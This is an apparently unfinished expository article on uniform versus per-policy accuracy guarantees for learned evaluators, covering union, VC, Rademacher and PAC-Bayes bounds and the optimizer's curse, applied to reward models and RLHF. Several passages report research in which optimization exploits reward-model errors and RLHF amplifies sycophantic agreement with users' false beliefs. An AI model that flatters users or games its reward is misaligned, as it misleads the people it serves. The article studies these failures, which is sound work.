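# Uniform and Per-Policy Guarantees When Optimizing Against a Learned Evaluator

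## Three kinds of accuracy claim about an evaluator

Per-policy and uniform guarantees are statements from statistical learning theory about how closely a learned score matches the quality it estimates. They matter when a program searches many options for the one with the best learned score, because the search can choose a bad option even if the score is accurate for each option taken alone. Developers run such searches when training language models on human feedback, as do analysts when choosing a treatment or advertising rule from historical records.

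The options are policies, which are rules for acting. A language model is a policy because it assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses and samples its answer from that distribution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard picture for language models. Each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r⋆(x, y), which might measure how helpful an answer is or whether a proof passes a checker. The true value V(π) of a policy π is the average true reward of its responses. Developers do not know r⋆, so they fit a substitute r̂, the evaluator, from data. The average of r̂ over the responses of π is the estimated value V̂(π). In other settings, the evaluator computes V̂(π) directly from logs of an older policy's decisions. The accuracy claims take the same form in both cases.

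### Reward models and best-of-N

The evaluators behind most chat systems are reward models, which developers train on human comparisons. An example in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training language models, has a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says which wavelengths scatter more; the other offers that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. A reward model compresses many thousands of such choices into one number per response, usually through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

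Pr(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model, typically a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, so that the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Comparing V̂ with V therefore requires choosing a common zero point first.

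The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so best-of-4 returns the second. The language model is unchanged, but the whole procedure is a new policy because it produces responses with different probabilities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat N as a way to control optimization pressure, since a larger N moves the selection further into the top of the score distribution. The other common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the model's parameters to raise the average learned reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the new response distribution has moved from the reference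 policy where training began.

### Average accuracy

Most published figures about reward models describe average accuracy, meaning small error averaged over one fixed distribution of cases. A typical source is the benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built in *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models, and in mid-2025 the best scored 84.1 out of 100 overall, with 98.4 on recognizing on-topic answers and 66.3 on checking precise instructions. Theorists prefer a squared error. Huang and colleagues use

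ε²(x) = the average of (r̂(x, y) − r⋆(x, y))² over responses y drawn from the reference policy π_ref.

Both measures depend on where the responses come from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explicitly defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution over pairs of outputs. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, and if those differ much from the benchmark's, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores correlated well with results under best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, however, results could drop sharply regardless of the benchmark score when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models.

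A reward model can have a small average error and still fail badly under best-of-N. Suppose a language model gives a certain worthless response to a prompt once in 1,000 draws. The reward model gives that response the top score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores every other response correctly and below 1. The mean squared error under π_ref is only 0.001. But best-of-1,000 returns the worthless response whenever it appears among the 1,000 draws, which happens 63% of the time. Best-of-5,000 returns it more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues point to such errors in the tail of the response distribution as the reason best-of-N can return high-scoring text that performs poorly.

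If average accuracy under π_ref is high, meaning the root-mean-square error is small, V̂(π_ref) must be close to V(π_ref). This guarantee covers only π_ref, and optimization moves the policy away from π_ref.

### Where "for every policy" stands

A guarantee useful to an optimizer has to say something about the other policies it might choose. Write Π for the policy class, the set of policies the optimizer can search, ε for the largest error anyone is willing to tolerate, and δ for the tolerated chance of failure. The per-policy guarantee is

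for every π in Π: Pr( |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The uniform guarantee is

Pr( for every π in Π: |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The two claims differ only in where "for every π in Π" appears. When it is outside the probability, we fix a policy, then draw the data, and the estimate for that policy is off by more than ε with probability at most δ. The datasets that produce bad estimates can differ from policy to policy. When it is inside, a single dataset must, with probability at least 1 − δ, give estimates within ε for all the policies at once. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) states this second condition as a bound on the largest error in the class, sup over π in Π of |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε, holding with high probability.

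Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 policies whose true values lie between 0.40 and 0.60. Each estimate has a 99% chance of being within 0.05 of the true value and a 1% chance of being off by 0.30, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely. Errors are independent across policies. The per-policy guarantee holds with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so anyone who asks about one particular policy can trust its estimate. But the chance that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.05 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The probability that at least one is off by 0.30 is therefore above 99.99%, and on average ten are.

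The overrated policies among those ten matter most to someone who picks the highest score. A policy underrated by 0.30 will not be picked, but one overrated by 0.30 scores at least 0.70, and no accurately scored policy can exceed 0.65. The winner is therefore overrated by 0.30 whenever any policy is, which happens with probability 99.3%. So a policy named in advance has a 1% chance of being misscored, while the winner has about a 99% chance, and its score then overstates its value. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

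The result in this example depends on the estimates failing independently. If all 1,000 failed on exactly the same datasets, the chance of any failure would stay at 1% and the two guarantees would coincide. Real policy classes fall somewhere between these cases, because similar policies share data and errors. The union bound covers the worst case by adding up the individual failure chances.

### Why the chosen policy escapes the per-policy guarantee

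The optimizer selects π̂, the policy in Π with the largest V̂(π). Since V̂ depends on the data, π̂ does too, and a different dataset would give different errors and possibly a different π̂. The per-policy guarantee applies only to policies fixed independently of the data, so substituting π̂ for π in its formula is invalid, as the jump from 1% to 99% shows. Yin and colleagues begin by noting that most work on estimating a policy's value from logged data assumes a fixed target policy and so gives no useful bound for a policy learned from the same data.

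Recent theory still needs an explicit step to get from a guarantee for a fixed policy to one for a learned policy. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) first proves an error bound for a fixed policy, then extends it to the whole policy class. The extended bound has an extra factor that grows with the complexity of the class. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) also extends its analysis from a fixed policy to a learned one only through uniform control over the class.

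Fresh data partly solves this problem. If some records are used neither to fit the evaluator nor in the search, then π̂ is a fixed policy with respect to those records, and a per-policy guarantee applies to a new estimate of its value computed from them. The new estimate measures how good π̂ is but doesn't help the search find a better policy, and using new estimates to choose among policies from many searches brings back the original problem.

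The probability in both guarantees refers to the draw of the training data. Once the evaluator is trained, V̂(π) − V(π) is a fixed number for each policy. "99%" describes how often the fitting procedure would succeed if it were repeated with new datasets, much as a confidence level describes a survey method rather than a particular survey. Developers train a reward model once and then query it millions of times, so Shapira and colleagues treat the learned reward as fixed when they analyse optimization. A second search with a new random seed faces the same errors as the first, so more queries don't average the errors out, and a longer search has more chances to find them.

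### From the largest error to regret

The uniform guarantee is worth its price because it controls regret, the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen. Let π⋆ be the best policy in Π. Adding and subtracting estimated values gives

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]
≤ 2 · sup over π in Π of |V̂(π) − V(π)|.

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest estimate, and each outer bracket is at most the largest error in the class. So if every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the chosen policy is within 0.10 of the best. Yin and colleagues give essentially this argument, which assumes nothing about the search except that it finds the policy with the highest estimate.

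Regret can equal the full bound of twice the largest error. Suppose one policy is worth 0.60 and another 0.40, and the evaluator underrates the better one and overrates the worse one by 0.10 each. Both score 0.50, and breaking the tie in favor of the worse policy gives a regret of 0.20. Often, though, the bound is loose. Among the 1,000 policies, the largest error is 0.30, so the bound allows a regret of 0.60, but the true values span only 0.20. The derivation uses only the amount by which the evaluator underrates the best policy and the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Errors on policies that are neither best nor chosen do not add to regret, so uniform accuracy is sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

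### Random and systematic error

How small the largest error can get depends on its source. Random error comes from having a finite sample. Another batch of comparisons would push it in another direction, and with enough data it shrinks toward zero. Systematic error is whatever would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Write V_∞(π) for the value the evaluator would settle on in that limit. For every policy,

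|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ |V̂(π) − V_∞(π)| + |V_∞(π) − V(π)|,

with random error first on the right and systematic error second. If random error is at most 0.02 across the class and systematic error at most 0.10, the regret bound is 0.24, and unlimited data lowers it only to 0.20. A theorem that assumes unbiased data sets the systematic term to zero, and its guarantee is then about agreement with the labels.

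In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization, where raising the learned score makes real quality worse, from ordinary overfitting because the metric was never quite right. This describes systematic error fairly but leaves out the case of the 1,000 policies, where the errors were pure chance and the search still went wrong.

Human labels contain both random and systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws on earlier results that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, whereas mislabelling that leans one way introduces an error that standard training does not remove. Shapira and colleagues showed that if raters, on a suitable average, prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it, then in the limit of unlimited data a reward model able to fit their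 preferences exactly will also score agreement higher. They then took prompts containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The experiment measures the tilt in finished reward models, but it does not isolate whether the tilt comes from the raters, which is the theory's explanation.

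Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the source in the training data. They rewrote responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three human judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and the reward models did so in more than half the cases involving vagueness or jargon. In a sample of the data behind those reward models, when only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of that preference. Fine-tuning on added pairs that labelled the exaggerated response as the worse one did reduce the disagreement, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

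## Mathematical bounds that cover every policy at once

The simplest evaluator is an average. A policy π answers n randomly drawn prompts, a fixed scorer grades each answer between 0 and 1, and V̂(π) is the mean grade. The bounds in this section limit only the random error, the gap between V̂(π) and its unlimited-data value V_∞(π). They hold for any scorer, so they do not limit any bias in the scorer itself.

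### From one policy to a million

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the bound for one fixed policy from two standard facts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how spread out an average of n independent scores in [0, 1] can be. For any t > 0,

E[e^(tn(V̂(π) − V_∞(π)))] ≤ e^(nt²/8).

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability, because a positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The chance that V̂(π) overshoots V_∞(π) by more than s is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2ns²). Undershooting has the same limit, so the two together have probability at most 2e^(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

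|V̂(π) − V_∞(π)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/2n).

With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.014.

For a list of N policies, the union bound adds up the N chances of failure. The total is at most 2Ne^(−2ns²), so with probability at least 1 − δ every policy on the list satisfies

|V̂(π) − V_∞(π)| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ)/2n).

For a million policies and the same 10,000 prompts, the error bound is about 0.030, roughly double the 0.014 for a single policy. The increase is this small because N appears inside a logarithm. Reducing the bound to 0.014 would take about 47,000 prompts. All the policies can answer the same prompts, since adding up failure probabilities does not require independence. Regret is at most twice the largest error, so the highest-scoring of the million policies is within 0.06 of the best, as the scorer measures it.

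N has to count every policy the search could have returned, which can be far more than the number it scored. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who has n records with random labels and k − 1 random yes-or-no features. The analyst checks how often each feature matches the label, then builds a majority vote from the features that matched more than half the time. When k = n, the vote appears to be right 67% of the time, although its true rate is 50%. The analyst scored only k rules, but the vote could have used any of 2^(k−1) sets of features, so ln N is about 0.69k and the error grows from order √(ln k/n) to order √(k/n). Smith gives the first rate for questions fixed in advance and the second for questions chosen in light of earlier answers. He also surveys methods that reduce the error by limiting what each answer reveals about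 the data.

### Classes too large to count

Language models can return far more than a million policies. Suppose a policy may give any reply of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), from a vocabulary of 50,000, to each of 1,000 prompts. There are 50,000^50 possible replies to each prompt and 50,000^50,000 policies, a number with about 235,000 digits. Its logarithm is about 541,000. With 10,000 random draws from the prompts, the union bound is

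√(541,000/20,000) ≈ 5.2.

An average of scores between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. The bound falls to 1 at about 270,000 draws and to 0.05 at about 108 million.

However, counting every policy separately can make the union bound much looser than necessary. Suppose the scorer is a deterministic program that marks each reply right or wrong. Two policies that are right on the same prompts then have the same V̂ and the same V_∞, so the union bound needs to count them only once. There are 2^1,000 patterns of right and wrong on 1,000 prompts. The natural logarithm of that number is 693, which lowers the bound from 5.2 to 0.19.

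The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this way of counting to infinite classes. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong. In the example it is 1,000, provided every prompt has at least one right and one wrong reply. For rules of the form "accept a reply if it is shorter than some cutoff", it is 1, even though there are infinitely many cutoffs, because no cutoff accepts the longer of two replies and rejects the shorter. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n cases when n ≥ d, so d·ln(en/d) replaces ln N, up to constant factors. The number of cases needed for a uniform error of ε grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

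Rademacher complexity does the same job for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. Give each case i a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and write sᵢ(π) for the score of policy π on that case. The complexity is

R = E[ sup over π in Π of (1/n) Σ σᵢ sᵢ(π) ],

which measures how well the best-matching policy in the class can fit pure noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy's estimate exceeds V_∞(π) by more than 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For a single policy R is zero, and the one-sided Hoeffding bound comes back. If the class can produce any pattern of scores at all, some policy scores 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere. R is then 1/2, and the bound exceeds 1.

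### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound can also divide δ unequally among policies. Each policy π gets a weight Q(π) before anyone sees the data, with the weights summing to 1, and is allowed a failure chance of δ·Q(π). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's error is then at most √((ln(1/Q(π)) + ln(2/δ))/2n), even if the list of policies is infinite. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a one-sided form of this bound to argue that the size of a class matters less than the weight assigned in advance to the chosen member. A weight of one in a million adds 13.8 to the numerator under the square root, whether the class has a million members or infinitely many.

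PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single policies to probability distributions over policies. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They rest on the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f and any two distributions P and Q, provided the terms are finite:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

Here KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(π)/Q(π)) over policies drawn from P. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) has a short proof for finite classes. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

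ln E_Q[e^f] ≥ ln Σ P(π)·(Q(π)e^(f(π))/P(π)) ≥ Σ P(π)·ln(Q(π)e^(f(π))/P(π)) = E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q),

where the sums run over policies to which P gives positive weight. In practical terms, P can favor policies with a large f only by moving away from Q. If the evaluator badly misjudges a set of policies that has 1% of the weight under Q, putting all of P's weight on that set requires a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or 4.6.

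To get a guarantee, let f(π) = λ(V̂(π) − V_∞(π)) for some λ > 0 chosen in advance. Hoeffding's inequality with t = λ/n shows that e^f averages at most e^(λ²/8n) over datasets, for each policy. Averaging over Q as well preserves this limit, because Q does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, E_Q[e^f] is at most e^(λ²/8n)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the entropy inequality and dividing by λ gives, for every P at once,

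E_P[V_∞] ≥ E_P[V̂] − λ/(8n) − (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The bound covers every P because the only random quantity in the argument is E_Q[e^f], which does not involve P. An optimizer can therefore choose any P using the data without invalidating the bound.

At the best λ for a given KL divergence, the amount subtracted is √((KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 0.012 when P equals Q, 0.025 at a KL divergence of 10, 0.072 at 100 and 0.22 at 1,000. Because λ cannot depend on the data, *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning* covers a list of values and adds the logarithm of the list's length. When Q spreads its weight evenly over N policies and P picks just one, the KL divergence is ln N and the bound becomes a one-sided union bound.

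### Resemblance to the KL penalty in training

The PAC-Bayes bound suggests choosing the P that maximizes E_P[V̂] − KL(P‖Q)/λ. Alquier shows that the solution, called the Gibbs posterior, multiplies the weight of each policy by an exponential of its estimate:

P(π) ∝ Q(π)·e^(λV̂(π)).

RLHF maximizes the average learned reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, restate its known solution, which is

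π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·e^(r̂(x, y)/β).

The formulas match, with 1/β in place of λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives the RLHF penalty a statistical purpose, keeping the policy near the region covered by the reward model's training data.

But the RLHF penalty does not provide the PAC-Bayes guarantee, because P and Q are distributions over policies, while π and π_ref are distributions over responses. π_ref gives the worthless response from the previous section once in 1,000 draws. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, from π_ref, and the reward model overrates that policy by the full 1. In the PAC-Bayes bound with 10,000 prompts, a KL divergence of 6.9 gives an error term of only 0.022.

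The entropy inequality is true in both settings, but its last term behaves differently in each. In PAC-Bayes, each policy's estimate averages n independent scores, so large errors are rare under Q and become rarer as n grows. A reward model's error on a given response is fixed, so if π_ref produces responses with large errors once in 1,000 draws, using more prompts does not change that rate.

### Whether learning requires uniform accuracy

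A search can have low regret even if the evaluator is wrong about many policies, but in binary classification, where every answer is right or wrong, learning is possible only when a uniform guarantee holds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call a problem learnable if some method's expected regret goes to zero as data accumulate, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. They recount the classical result that a binary classification problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, meaning that the evaluator's largest error across the class shrinks to zero. Both are true exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If it is infinite, then for any sample size n there are 2n cases on which every pattern of labels is possible, and n of the labels give no information about the others.

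Outside classification, a problem can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails. Vapnik noticed a simple example, a class in which one option beats all the others on every possible case. The learner always picks that option, however poor its estimates of the others are. Vapnik set such problems aside as trivial, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a nontrivial example.

In their example, the learner chooses a vector h of length at most 1. Each record reveals a random half of the coordinates, and the loss of h on that record is the length of its revealed part. The best choice is the zero vector, which has a loss of 0. With 20 records and slightly over a million coordinates, the chance that at least one coordinate stays hidden in every record is above 63%. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has an estimated loss of 0 but a true expected loss of 1/2, and a learner that minimizes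 the estimated loss can choose it. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate stays hidden however many records there are, so the largest gap between estimated and true loss never falls below 1/2. In a slightly modified version, the estimated loss has only one minimizer, and its true loss is at least 1/2 even though 0.01 is attainable.

Adding a penalty of (c/2)‖h‖² to the cost solves the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that replacing one of the n records then changes the chosen vector's cost on any case by at most 4L²/(cn), where L limits how fast the cost can change with h. A learner with this property, called stability, does about as well on a fresh record as on one it trained on, since swapping the two would hardly have changed its choice. If c shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, the regret on the original problem goes to zero. Uniform convergence still fails, because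 the vector along the hidden coordinate still has an error of 1/2. The errors fail to converge uniformly even among very short vectors, and no fixed limit on length works for every data distribution, so the penalty does more than shrink the class.

Unlike VC dimension, which is a property of the class, stability is a property of the search method. Li and colleagues use stability to analyze RLHF with a KL penalty, assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the training prompts come to cover those features well enough. The trained policy's regret on the penalized objective then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. Their analysis assumes the learner sees true rewards on those prompts, so it covers the error from having too few prompts but not error in a reward model.

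### Deep networks and vacuous bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raised a different objection, that a uniform bound may be unable to show that a learned model does well on new data even when it does. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and computed two published bounds as the training set size n grew. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds depend on the size of the network's weights, which grew with the training set. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

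Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases a better choice of class would not help. In the simplest case, each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and many that contain only noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the informative coordinates but also fits the noise in its training examples. The noise in new inputs is different and has little effect, so the test error is below some small ε. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset that is exactly as probable as the original, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound has to hold for this classifier on nearly all datasets, including ones like the reversed set, where its measured error is 1 and its true error is below ε. The bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even when the class contains only classifiers that the training method would produce,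 all with test error below ε. They found the same pattern in a trained neural network with 100,000 hidden units.

The direction of the error matters for optimization. On the reversed dataset, the classifier looks much worse than it is, so an optimizer would not choose it. That increases regret only if the classifier is the best option. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem applies to two-sided bounds and would not rule out a purely one-sided bound, but they say they know of no easy way to make existing techniques purely one-sided. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights.

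The theorem does not contradict the equivalence for binary classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability, which requires success on every distribution, and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence still works when applied to a stand-in for the learned model. In one example, the stand-in is the model the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. They prove that the stand-ins form a class with small uniform error, then separately bound how much the real model differs from its stand-in. Together, these steps give useful limits on the real model's error in linear regression and in an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Part of the objection still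 holds, because uniform convergence accounts for only some of the result.

Other researchers responded by computing bounds for real models. Wilson argues that weighted union bounds and PAC-Bayes describe how deep networks generalize, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not, because they penalize a class for being able to fit noise. The size of the compressed model file can replace ln(1/Q(π)), so a huge network gets a good bound if it compresses well. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) obtains non-vacuous bounds this way for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with 20 training tokens and 3 bits of storage per parameter. The model's average prediction loss on its training text is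 about 2, and the bound adds about 1.8 for new text. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11, so the bound is loose but informative.

These figures show that Nagarajan and Kolter's examples don't represent every large network. But the figures apply to predicting the next token in text like the training data, and they don't bound a reward model's error once an optimizer has moved the policy toward unusual responses.

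### Error that more prompts cannot remove

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply PAC-Bayes to RLHF and keep the scorer's error separate. They bound the gap between the objective a developer computes and the one the developer would compute with true rewards and unlimited data. Their bound is a sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error** comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. It contains the KL divergence between distributions over the model's parameters, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows.
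- **Reward error** is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution.
- **Clipping error** arises because training code estimates the KL penalty from samples and cuts off extreme values.

Only the sampling error depends on how many policies the developer chooses among, and the increase is often small. If a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and picks the one that scores best on 10,000 prompts, the KL divergence is ln 20, or 3.0. In the simple union bound from the start of this section, choosing among 20 policies instead of 1 raises the error limit from 0.014 to 0.018. Generating more responses to the same prompts reduces only part of the sampling error. Tang and colleagues find that, for a fixed total number of responses, their bound is tightest when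 each response is to a different prompt.

The reward error can be much larger. For the worthless response, the root-mean-square error under π_ref is √0.001, or about 0.032. When the prompts come from the same source as in reward-model training, the square of the coverage coefficient is the average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))² over responses drawn from π_ref. A policy that always gives the worthless response makes it 1,000 times as likely as before, so the average is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 and the coefficient is about 32. Multiplying the coefficient by the root-mean-square error gives 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy. The calculation does not depend on the number of evaluation prompts. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to what the optimized policy produces, which could lower both the reward model's error and the coefficient, but they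 do not derive how many comparisons that would take.

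## The optimizer's curse and the disappointing winner

The bounds above limit the largest error in a class. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the average error of the chosen option. A decision maker estimates the value of every option, picks the one with the highest estimate and later learns its true value. Smith and Winkler showed that the decision maker should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average over repeated datasets. Unbiased estimates have no systematic error, so V_∞ equals V and the disappointment comes entirely from random error and selection.

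### Why the winner disappoints

For a short proof, take the earlier formula that splits regret into three brackets and average it over datasets. The best policy π⋆ does not depend on the data, so its estimate is right on average and the first bracket, V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆), averages to zero. The second bracket is never positive. The third, V̂(π̂) − V(π̂), must therefore be at least as large as regret on average:

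E[V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] ≥ E[V(π⋆) − V(π̂)] ≥ 0.

The left side is the expected disappointment and the middle is the expected regret, so expected regret is never larger than expected disappointment. Expected regret can't be negative because no policy is worth more than π⋆. Expected disappointment is strictly positive if another policy has any chance of outscoring π⋆. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

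Regret can be much smaller than disappointment. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is the average of the highest estimate, which is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Regret is zero because all three options are equally good. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also emphasizes that the curse is an overoptimistic forecast and that the decision itself may be sensible.

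Disappointment shrinks when the options differ clearly in value, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error that affected the disappointment figures for three options whose true values are Δ apart. The expected disappointment is 0.54 at Δ = 1, not 0.22, and 0.21 at Δ = 2, not 0.05. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time at Δ = 1 and 92% of the time at Δ = 2. A wrong choice at Δ = 1 gives up at least 1 in true value, so regret averages at least 0.27 and accounts for half or more of the disappointment.

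### Oil leases and capital budgets

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a version of this effect in 1971, while trying to explain poor returns on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, recounts their argument. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate. The highest bid tends to come from the company whose experts overestimated the most. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) derived the effect from a formal model and found that it held well beyond the case the engineers considered.

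The evidence from the leases is mixed. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which lost an average of $192,128 each in present value. In a second analysis of the same sales, with a different discount rate and different oil prices, the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. Thaler distinguishes two meanings of the winner's curse: the winner may lose money, or may merely earn less than expected. The optimizer's curse is the second kind, except that one decision maker compares many estimates instead of many bidders having one each.

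Brown made the corresponding point about company investments in a 1974 note that *The Optimizer's Curse* cites. Firms reject projects with low estimates, so the projects they adopt look overestimated afterward. The gap between what an option delivers and what the analysis predicted is called "postdecision surprise", a term that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) attributes to Harrison and March (1984).

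*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) applies the same reasoning to a dispute about public works. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had argued that cost overruns on transport projects are too one-sided to be honest mistakes, and so must reflect deception by promoters. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that even unbiased forecasts produce one-sided errors among the chosen projects whenever the forecasts influence the choice. They don't deny that deception happens, but argue that the overruns alone can't establish it. They also proved that a stricter cutoff makes the average overestimate larger, although the chosen projects still outperform the average candidate.

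### How the bias grows with the search

Suppose N policies are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The winner's overestimate is then the largest of the N errors, which we write as M. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t, √(2 ln N)/σ, gives

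E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as N grows, although slowly.

| Policies searched (N) | Average overestimate of the winner | Limit σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

Going from ten policies to a million roughly triples the overestimate. When the estimate is an average of 10,000 independent grades between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.005, so the best-looking of a million equal policies is overrated by at most about 0.024 on average. The union bound for the same case was 0.030, so a uniform guarantee is not much looser than necessary when the policies are about equally good and their errors are independent.

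A larger search also finds better policies if the true values vary. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ as the noise. The winner of 10 then scores 2.18σ above the average policy, and the winner of 1,000 scores 4.58σ above it. Half of each lead is real, so the winner's true advantage over the average policy and the disappointment both rise from 1.09σ to 2.29σ. The even split is a property of the normal distribution, and experiments would have to show whether a reward model's errors resemble Gaussian noise.

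### A bound for any way of choosing

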